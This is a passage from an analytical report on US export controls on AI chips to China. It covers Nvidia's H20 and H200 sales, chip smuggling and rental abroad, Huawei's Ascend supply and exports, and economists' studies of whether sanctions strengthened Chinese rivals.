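The H200, a much better chip, fared somewhat better. At first, buyers could not meet both Washington's and Beijing's demands. According to Tom's Hardware, American rules required Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to reserve Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Months after the January 2026 rule change, Nvidia had orders but had delivered no chips. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible.

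ByteDance and Tencent received the first real deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Hong Kong may have seemed to satisfy both governments, since US export rules treat it as part of China and Beijing does not count it as the mainland.

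| Quarter ending | Chip | Nvidia's sales of it to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | H20 | None |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million |
| July 2026 | H200 | Under 1% of data-centre revenue |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion |

The figures come from Nvidia's statements to investors. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) gives the July 2026 figure. "Under 1%" of Nvidia's data-centre revenue could still be several hundred million dollars. In the same filings, Nvidia reported a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of its financial year and said that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling all the chips it had licences for.

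The $2.4 billion in H200 sales is the best available evidence of what Chinese companies buy when they have a choice. At $27,000 per chip, it equals about 89,000 H200s, which is consistent with a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Huawei averages $3 billion a quarter in 2026, so Nvidia was earning about 80% as much with an old chip and only partial access to the market. Chinese companies bought the H200s despite a 25% American tariff, official disapproval in China and the risk that supplies would stop again.

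Huawei was probably selling more than its average by then, because full-scale 950PR shipments were due to begin in the second half of the year. Some buyers may also have been stocking up while they could, so $2.4 billion a quarter might not have lasted. But I doubt buyers who considered Ascend a full substitute would go to this much trouble for a 2024 chip.

China's restriction on imports is well documented, but there is less evidence for how many Nvidia chips are waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that about 600,000 H200s were there in early November. That is about two thirds of Huawei's output for the year. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Perhaps Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sold,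 intermediaries had bought some elsewhere, or the number is wrong.

On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang, who had resigned less than two weeks earlier, returned as chief executive on 23 November and has since defended the sales. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes him telling lawmakers that America is stronger when its companies "compete — and win". As of 3 December, though, Nvidia had not announced that it would resume shipments.

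### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's official sales leave out the chips that reach China illegally. Huang had long denied that this was happening, but he changed his position in December 2026. In a prepared statement for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and former Nvidia customer, had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the day he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee in public, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

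Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* how Huang thinks Nvidia's chips reach buyers it has never dealt with. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. At some point after that, a server goes to one of these unknown buyers. Huang said that not knowing the end users was "a real problem for the world, for us". Nvidia says it obeyed the law, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

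The Megaspeed case is the best-known example, but it is still only a suspicion. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Singapore has investigated whether servers declared as going to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating too. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. House Republicans said that Huang couldn't tell them how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

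Huang's testimony therefore confirms that smuggling happens but not how much. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington blocked the H20.

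The estimates vary widely, but the middle one, 140,000 smuggled chips, would make smuggling important. If all of those chips were as powerful as an H100, they would have had about two thirds as much computing power as all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024. The same number of chips would equal only about 16% of the 880,000 H100-equivalents Huawei may make in 2026.

Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips after they are sold. It plans to use the software with cloud companies outside the United States, and EconoTimes reports that the programme will cover more than 100,000 chips already in use. That is a small start compared with the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Huang conceded that some customers and countries may refuse the software.

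### Rented chips

Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad until the November 2026 rule restricted it. Megaspeed, for example, sold them computing time from data centres in South-East Asia. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

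There is no official figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department didn't give one even when it announced its new rule on remote access (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). This is a serious gap in the evidence, because if they rent a lot, Huawei supplies a much smaller share of the computing power they use than of what they buy at home.

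Renting chips abroad also makes Ascend's sales harder to interpret. A company can train its model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia and serve it to Chinese users on Ascend chips in Guizhou. All the chips it bought in China would be Huawei's, and an analyst counting them would conclude that the company had abandoned Nvidia, even though it still depended on Nvidia for training, the hardest part.

The November rule should make this clearer once it applies to existing data centres in February 2027. If those data centres' large Chinese customers then lose their rented chips, they will want even more chips from Huawei, and prices in China will probably rise again because Huawei can't quickly increase production. A modest change in Chinese prices would suggest that these customers had never rented many chips or had found another way to get Nvidia's.

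### Ascend abroad

Foreign buyers can usually choose Nvidia instead, and so far there is little sign of them choosing Ascend.

| Place | What Huawei or the buyer has done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2025 | A deputy minister announced a plan for 3,000 Ascend chips | Her office withdrew the statement |
| Malaysia, 2026 | The government is considering the 910C for a national AI project | Nothing signed |
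| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | Huawei offered small numbers of 910Bs in 2025 | Talks, with no deal reported at the time |
| Latin America | Huawei is studying whether to use Ascend in its own cloud | No timetable |

Malaysia has come closest to being the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from September that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) project. The sources were anonymous, and the number of chips was undecided. Even if Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get fewer than 25,000, or under 2% of Huawei's output for 2026. The political effect could be much larger than the commercial one, since Malaysia would be openly ignoring the American warning against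 using the 910C.

The Gulf states have more money than Malaysia, but Huawei had few chips to offer them. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering chips in the low thousands to possible customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and that the Emirates had shown little interest. A few thousand 910Bs would be a small fraction of the chips in a large modern data centre.

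Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, said the company was considering using the Ascend 950 for its own services there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). He declined to say when, because the chip was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. Huawei also planned to offer computing time on its Atlas 950 system to customers outside China from 30 November. Renting out computing time may be an easier way into foreign markets than selling chips, because customers can try Ascend without buying enough chips to fill a data centre.

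However, the lack of exports is imperfect evidence of Ascend's quality. Foreign buyers face legal risk, and Huawei has reason to limit exports while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are waiting for chips. It was offering Malaysia the 910C, an older model, while the 950 was in limited production. Exports will be a better test of Ascend once Huawei has chips to spare.

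## Did the controls create the rival? Timing, incentives and counterfactuals

Huawei overtook Nvidia in China after Washington restricted Nvidia's sales there, as critics of the controls had predicted. But the order of events doesn't prove that the restrictions caused Huawei's success. Beijing was already subsidising a domestic chip industry, and Huawei was already selling AI chips. The release of ChatGPT, less than two months after the October 2022 rule, also raised demand for AI chips everywhere.

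### The critics' argument, step by step

1. Without Nvidia's best chips, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, so it has guaranteed customers.
2. Huawei spends the revenue on research and factories.
3. Developers who have to use Ascend learn CANN and improve it.
4. Huawei makes more chips, which spreads the cost of design and software over more units and teaches its factories to waste fewer dies.
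5. Huawei exports the cheaper, better chips to countries that now buy from Nvidia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been making this argument for years. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He repeated the 95% figure in an Associated Press interview in 2026 and called his Chinese competitors "giants", according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In December 2026 he warned again that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, EconoTimes reports. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, made a similar case in July 2025, arguing that sales of the weakened H20 would stop Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to itself.

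Both men had something to gain. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) notes that Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, and Sacks was defending his own administration's decision.

Some analysts with less at stake share part of their view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which warned that Chinese companies would respond to controls by designing American parts out of their products. It also cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers learn to do more with less computing power. The Brookings argument is about Chinese AI models and doesn't depend on Huawei, since a lab could learn to economise on a small stock of Nvidia chips without using Ascend chips at all.

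### Huawei's thanks

In June 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, thanked the US government for enabling China's "semiconductor industry chain to truly grow" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). Ren Zhengfei also thanked Trump in an interview that October and said the crackdown had made Huawei "a company of our own country", Stan reports.

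Huang says that Huawei gains when Nvidia cannot sell, while Xu and Ren were talking mainly about Huawei's loss of foreign suppliers, which they say forced China to develop its own. Taken literally, their argument counts against the input controls, which Huang's argument does not address.

There are good reasons not to take it literally. Huawei has an interest in discrediting sanctions, and it wants its customers and the Chinese government to see it as unstoppable. Xu himself had conceded in 2025 that China would lag in chipmaking for a long time. And Beijing would hardly have asked Washington to relax its controls on memory if it thought those controls were helping China.

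### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the controls dispute the argument's first step, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for its existing customers. They add that Beijing would eventually have steered buyers towards Huawei anyway. *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Chinese state-backed media were still calling for technological self-reliance, even as Chinese investors welcomed Huang's return to Nvidia.

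They also argue that American chips would give China more computing power immediately, whatever happened to Huawei later. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He has an interest too, since Chinese labs compete with Anthropic. McGuire, who makes the most detailed case for the controls, worked on technology policy in the White House under Biden, whose administration wrote the 2022 rule.

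### Three million H200s

McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The comparison assumes that Huawei does very well, making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. By total processing performance, the H200s would still have about 2.3 times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output and 1.5 times that of its 2027 output.

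The comparison looks even stronger with newer production figures. Three million H200s would have about 3.4 times as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. McGuire adds that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

But Nvidia was never likely to sell that many. The January 2026 rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number American customers have received. By McGuire's figures, Nvidia made roughly three million chips of the H200's generation in 2024 and 2025 combined, across several models and all customers, so the cap was probably well under 1.5 million. Three million H200s at $27,000 each would also cost $81 billion, far more than Huang's $50 billion estimate of China's whole AI market. In its best quarter, Nvidia actually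 sold about 89,000. McGuire's calculation is still a good guide to how much each H200 would add.

Huang answers that licensed sales preserve American influence, because Chinese developers who have Nvidia chips keep writing software for them. Critics can also point out that the benefit fades quickly. McGuire reports that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a cluster just large enough to train a leading model in 2026 would provide less than 6% of the computing power needed to train one in 2028. Supporters can reply that two years is a long time in AI, and that the same trend will also make Huawei's future chips matter less.

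### What each kind of control does

A simple model helps to separate the effects of the two kinds of control:

$Q = \min(D, L, M)$

Here $Q$ is the number of Ascends Huawei sells in a year, $D$ is the number customers want, $L$ is the number it has logic dies for, and $M$ is the number it has memory for. Chip controls raise $D$ by removing the main alternative, while input controls lower $L$ and $M$.

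The table shows the results in millions of chips. The 1.5 million is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, and the 5 million is roughly how many 910Cs Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make that year if it had enough memory. The other inputs are made up.

| Controls in force | Demand | Dies | Memory | Ascends sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Chip controls only | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
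| Input controls only | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Keeping Nvidia out doubles Huawei's sales if there are no input controls, as the critics say, but makes no difference if there are, because a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output before demand does. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against blocking Nvidia's sales while letting Huawei buy from TSMC and Samsung, which has never been Washington's policy. However, leaked TSMC dies and stockpiled memory brought 2024 and 2025 closer to that case than Washington intended.

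The model treats all memory as one supply, but dies are more likely than memory to limit output of the 950PR. Extra demand still wouldn't help Huawei make more 950PRs in the short run, because SMIC's production cycle is so long.

Nvidia would have to sell a lot of chips before Huawei lost any orders, because it would first be meeting demand that no other supplier could. If Chinese suppliers earn about $15 billion in 2026 and the whole market is worth $25 billion to $50 billion, the remaining $10 billion to $35 billion would pay for 370,000 to 1.3 million H200s. Nvidia's best quarter, repeated for a year, would come to about 360,000 chips, just below the low end of that range.

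Small Nvidia sales would hardly affect Huawei. To take many of Huawei's customers, the critics would have to accept sales on the scale of McGuire's three million, which would meanwhile give China several times as much AI computing power as Huawei can make.

### Can a captive market pay for later capacity?

Even when extra demand can't raise Huawei's output, it raises prices, and Huawei can invest the extra money. But a 20% price premium might bring in only $2 billion a year, while Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. Huawei also spent an estimated $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, nearly as much as it earned from AI chips in 2025. Most of that money must have come from its other businesses or the state, so Huawei could probably have afforded the equipment without a captive market for Ascend.

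The certainty of having customers may matter more than the extra cash. A company is more willing to build a factory if it knows that its customers can't go elsewhere. CXMT, for example, can plan to sell advanced memory despite its poor yields because Chinese chip designers can't legally import better stacks. The control on memory, which is an input control, created that market. So Xu and Ren have a point here, whatever their motives. Input controls limit Huawei today, but they also help the Chinese suppliers that may one day remove the limit.

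Critics also say that lost sales leave Nvidia with less money for research, which slows its progress while Huawei catches up. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, models a complete break in chip trade between the United States and China. In the model, American companies lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of that, while South Korean companies gain $21 billion and European ones $15 billion. The Chinese share would probably be larger for AI chips alone, because no Korean or European company is ready to replace Nvidia. Still, even a report that recommends keeping controls to a minimum finds that most of the lost sales go to companies outside China.

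### What came first

Ascend is older than the sanctions on Huawei. Beijing set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and in 2015 launched Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to lead in high-tech industries. Huawei announced the first two Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before Washington put the company on the Entity List and four years before the chip controls. A new chip takes years to design, so the project must have started well before the announcement. The controls therefore did not create Ascend, and at most made it grow faster.

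If export controls did create a rival to Nvidia, the effect might be visible in investment. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) gives Huawei's research spending for several years, from which readers can calculate its growth rate.

| Period | Research spending (billion yuan) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018, before the Entity List | 59.6 to 101.5 | 19% |
| 2018 to 2019, the year of listing | 101.5 to 131.6 | 30% |
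| 2019 to 2022, after listing | 131.6 to 161.5 | 7% |

Huawei's research spending jumped in the year of the sanctions, then grew much more slowly than it had before them. It is now more than $27 billion, or roughly 190 billion yuan, which means it has grown only about 5% a year since the 2022 chip controls. Huawei kept raising its research budget even as the sanctions cut into its sales, so research took up a larger share of its revenue. The totals show no research boom after the chip controls, but they cover the whole company, and Huawei may have moved money from phones to AI chips.

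State funding and equipment purchases fit the critics' account better. Beijing's second chip fund, launched in October 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, and its third, launched in May 2024, had 344 billion. Each came within two years of a major American rule and was much larger than the fund before it. Huawei's purchases of chipmaking equipment also rose sharply after 2022. Both responses make most sense as attempts to replace foreign factories and tools, so they are better evidence about the effects of the input controls than about those of the ban on Nvidia's chips.

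The input controls also did some of what Washington intended. China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5% after October 2022, according to *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean research institute KIEP. But the decline was greatest in regions with advanced or foreign-owned factories, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, and Dutch exports to China rose. The overall figure therefore overstates how much equipment Chinese-owned companies lost.

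Caixin's *Chinese Semiconductor Stocks Nosedive as U.S. Tightens Chip Export Controls* (2022) reports that shares fell after the October 2022 rule because investors expected Chinese manufacturers and designers to lose access to key components. The rule restricted both Nvidia's chips and chipmaking equipment. If investors had thought protection from Nvidia was worth more than the lost supplies, the shares should have risen. This was only their view in the first week, and they could have been wrong.

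### What Beijing did when Nvidia could sell

China's treatment of Nvidia changed sharply after the controls. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of the market, if Huang's figure is right, even though Made in China 2025 had been running for years and Ascend had been on sale since 2019. Afterward, Beijing restricted purchases of the H20 and the H200, although Washington had allowed their sale.

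For the critics, this is some of the best evidence that Beijing tolerated dependence on Nvidia until Washington showed how easily it could cut off the supply. But Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and had few chips to sell for the next two years, so Beijing couldn't have told companies to buy Ascends instead. It started to push them once Huawei had stock, much of it made from dies that TSMC had unknowingly supplied. The dates therefore also fit the explanation that Beijing was waiting for Huawei to have enough chips.

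McGuire offered a third explanation in December 2025, calling China's refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get Washington to offer better chips. If so, China should have welcomed the much more powerful H200, but it held most of them back. Protecting domestic suppliers now looks like a more likely motive, though Beijing could still be bargaining for even better chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell.

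Even if the critics are right that the chip controls turned Beijing against Nvidia, their remedy of lifting the controls would not bring back the market of 2022. Beijing now decides how many Nvidia chips come in, and it can set the number low enough for Huawei to sell everything it makes. China would then get useful American chips without giving up its protected market.

### What economists have measured

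Economists have tried to isolate the effects of export controls by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones, before and after a control began. If both groups were following the same trend beforehand, any gap that opens afterwards is a reasonable estimate of the control's effect.

Studies of the Entity List reach conflicting results. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that sanctioned companies filed more patents and spent more on research. Hayakawa and Yang found no change in research spending. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found that patenting fell. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) looked at company finances and found large losses.

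*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) tracks suppliers to sanctioned Chinese companies. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted products with both civilian and military uses.

| Study | Companies and years | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Patents and research spending up |
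| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and IT companies on Chinese stock exchanges, 2015–2022 | Research spending unchanged, assets down 6%, subsidies up 23% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 sanctioned companies among about 28,000 with patents, 2006–2021 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 sanctioned companies, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, assets down 36%, employment down 33% |
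| Crosignani and colleagues | Sanctioned companies and their suppliers | Chinese suppliers replace American ones |
| Liu and colleagues | 10,382 importers, 2000–2013 | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |

The disagreement about research spending probably comes partly from the choice of comparison companies. Washington tends to sanction productive, heavily subsidised companies, which might have increased their research anyway. Hayakawa and Yang therefore match each sanctioned company with one that looked about equally likely to be sanctioned. They also suggest that some earlier studies misread a rise in research as a share of assets, which happened because assets shrank. But their results cover only the first year or so after listing, so they could miss a slower response.

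Cao and colleagues find that the fall in patents came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors. Companies without such ties filed more patents than before, and the most innovative companies lost less than others. Huawei is among China's biggest research spenders, so the average result may be too pessimistic for it.

The revenue losses grow from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. But only 149 of more than 1,200 sanctioned Chinese companies had enough data for the study, and a company needed at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes any that quickly collapsed. Albertson and colleagues also can't see whether a company moved its business to a new firm with a different name. Before it was sanctioned, the average company in the study had about 640 employees and annual revenue of 700 million yuan. Huawei's research budget alone was 230 times that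 revenue in 2022, and most of these companies could not count on the same help from the state.

None of the six studies tests the chip controls directly. The closest parallel to Huawei is a group of Chinese suppliers studied by Liu and colleagues. These companies made the kinds of goods that the 2007 rule stopped American exporters from selling, so they gained a protected market, as Huawei did in AI chips. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361%, while their other patenting barely changed.

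This is weaker support for the critics than it appears. The percentage is large mainly because companies started from a base of only about 0.02 patent applications a year, which rose by 0.07. The economists also identified suppliers and customers from 2014 tax records, assuming that the relationships had been similar earlier. When they match similar companies, the importers that lost access to American goods still show an increase in patents, but the increase in their research spending is no longer statistically significant. Unlike the later controls, the 2007 rule did not restrict one industry's access to machines, memory and foundries together.

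Crosignani and colleagues find a similar shift in who sells to whom. After Washington sanctioned a Chinese company, the company dropped American suppliers and took on Chinese ones, and its total number of suppliers stayed about the same. Non-American companies that already supplied it also earned more. But the study counts supplier relationships and doesn't measure whether the new parts were as good, so a chip designer that replaced TSMC with SMIC, a worse foundry, would show no change in its number of suppliers.

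The studies fit the two-sided model fairly well. Companies that lose foreign supplies usually shrink or stop growing, although some respond with more research. Domestic companies that make substitutes gain customers and do more research. Huawei is in both positions, since it has lost its foreign suppliers and its main foreign competitor. The studies can't show which effect is larger in its case.

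The evidence also gives little support to the idea that export controls stop American companies from investing. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that affected American suppliers lost 8.6% of their revenue and cut employment by 6.6%, but did not significantly reduce capital spending. Nvidia had more to lose than most because it earned 20% to 25% of its revenue from China before the controls, but it has since grown enormously by selling to customers outside China.

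Less evidence supports the last step of the critics' argument, that controls help Chinese companies expand abroad. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patents in technologies under American restrictions with patents in other fields. American applications in China fell by between 12% and 40%, and Chinese companies also filed fewer patents overseas. The paper suggests that a shrinking American market had reduced Chinese companies' incentive to innovate. Patents are an indirect measure of export plans, but if the restrictions were preparing Chinese companies to compete worldwide, one would expect their overseas filings to rise.

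### How the answer changes with time

For 2026 and 2027, supporters of the controls have the better argument. Supplies of memory and dies limit how many Ascends Huawei can make, so the ban on Nvidia's best chips adds little to Huawei's output while depriving China of computing power. In this period, Huawei gains mainly from higher prices and, as DeepSeek's work on Ascend shows, better software.

The balance could shift around the end of the decade, as Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease by 2028. Suppose that in the model above, Huawei has enough memory for 6 million chips instead of 1.5 million, and everything else stays the same. It would then sell 4 million Ascends with Nvidia shut out and 2 million with Nvidia in the market, so a ban that made no difference in 2026 would double Huawei's sales.

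Demand will probably grow too, which would delay that point. If Chinese companies wanted 10 million Ascends even with Nvidia in the market, Huawei would still sell every chip it could make. McGuire expects the shortage to get worse because demand for AI computing is growing exponentially while Chinese production is growing more slowly. The critics' argument holds only if Chinese supply catches up with demand and Huawei then keeps the customers and software it gained during the shortage.

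Over still longer periods, the historical evidence partly supports the critics. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have had limited success in stopping technology from spreading in the long run, and that investing in new technology is a better way to keep a lead. Liu and colleagues found that the extra patenting after the 2007 rule lasted at least six years. But a control that fails in the long run can still achieve its purpose if that purpose is to delay a competitor during a few important years.

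The two sides therefore disagree partly about which years matter. Someone who expects the next two or three years of AI development to be decisive should worry most about giving China more computing power now. Someone who expects a contest lasting decades should worry more about Chinese companies building their software and factories around Huawei. Better production estimates won't settle this, because the answer depends on how quickly AI develops and how long an early lead lasts.
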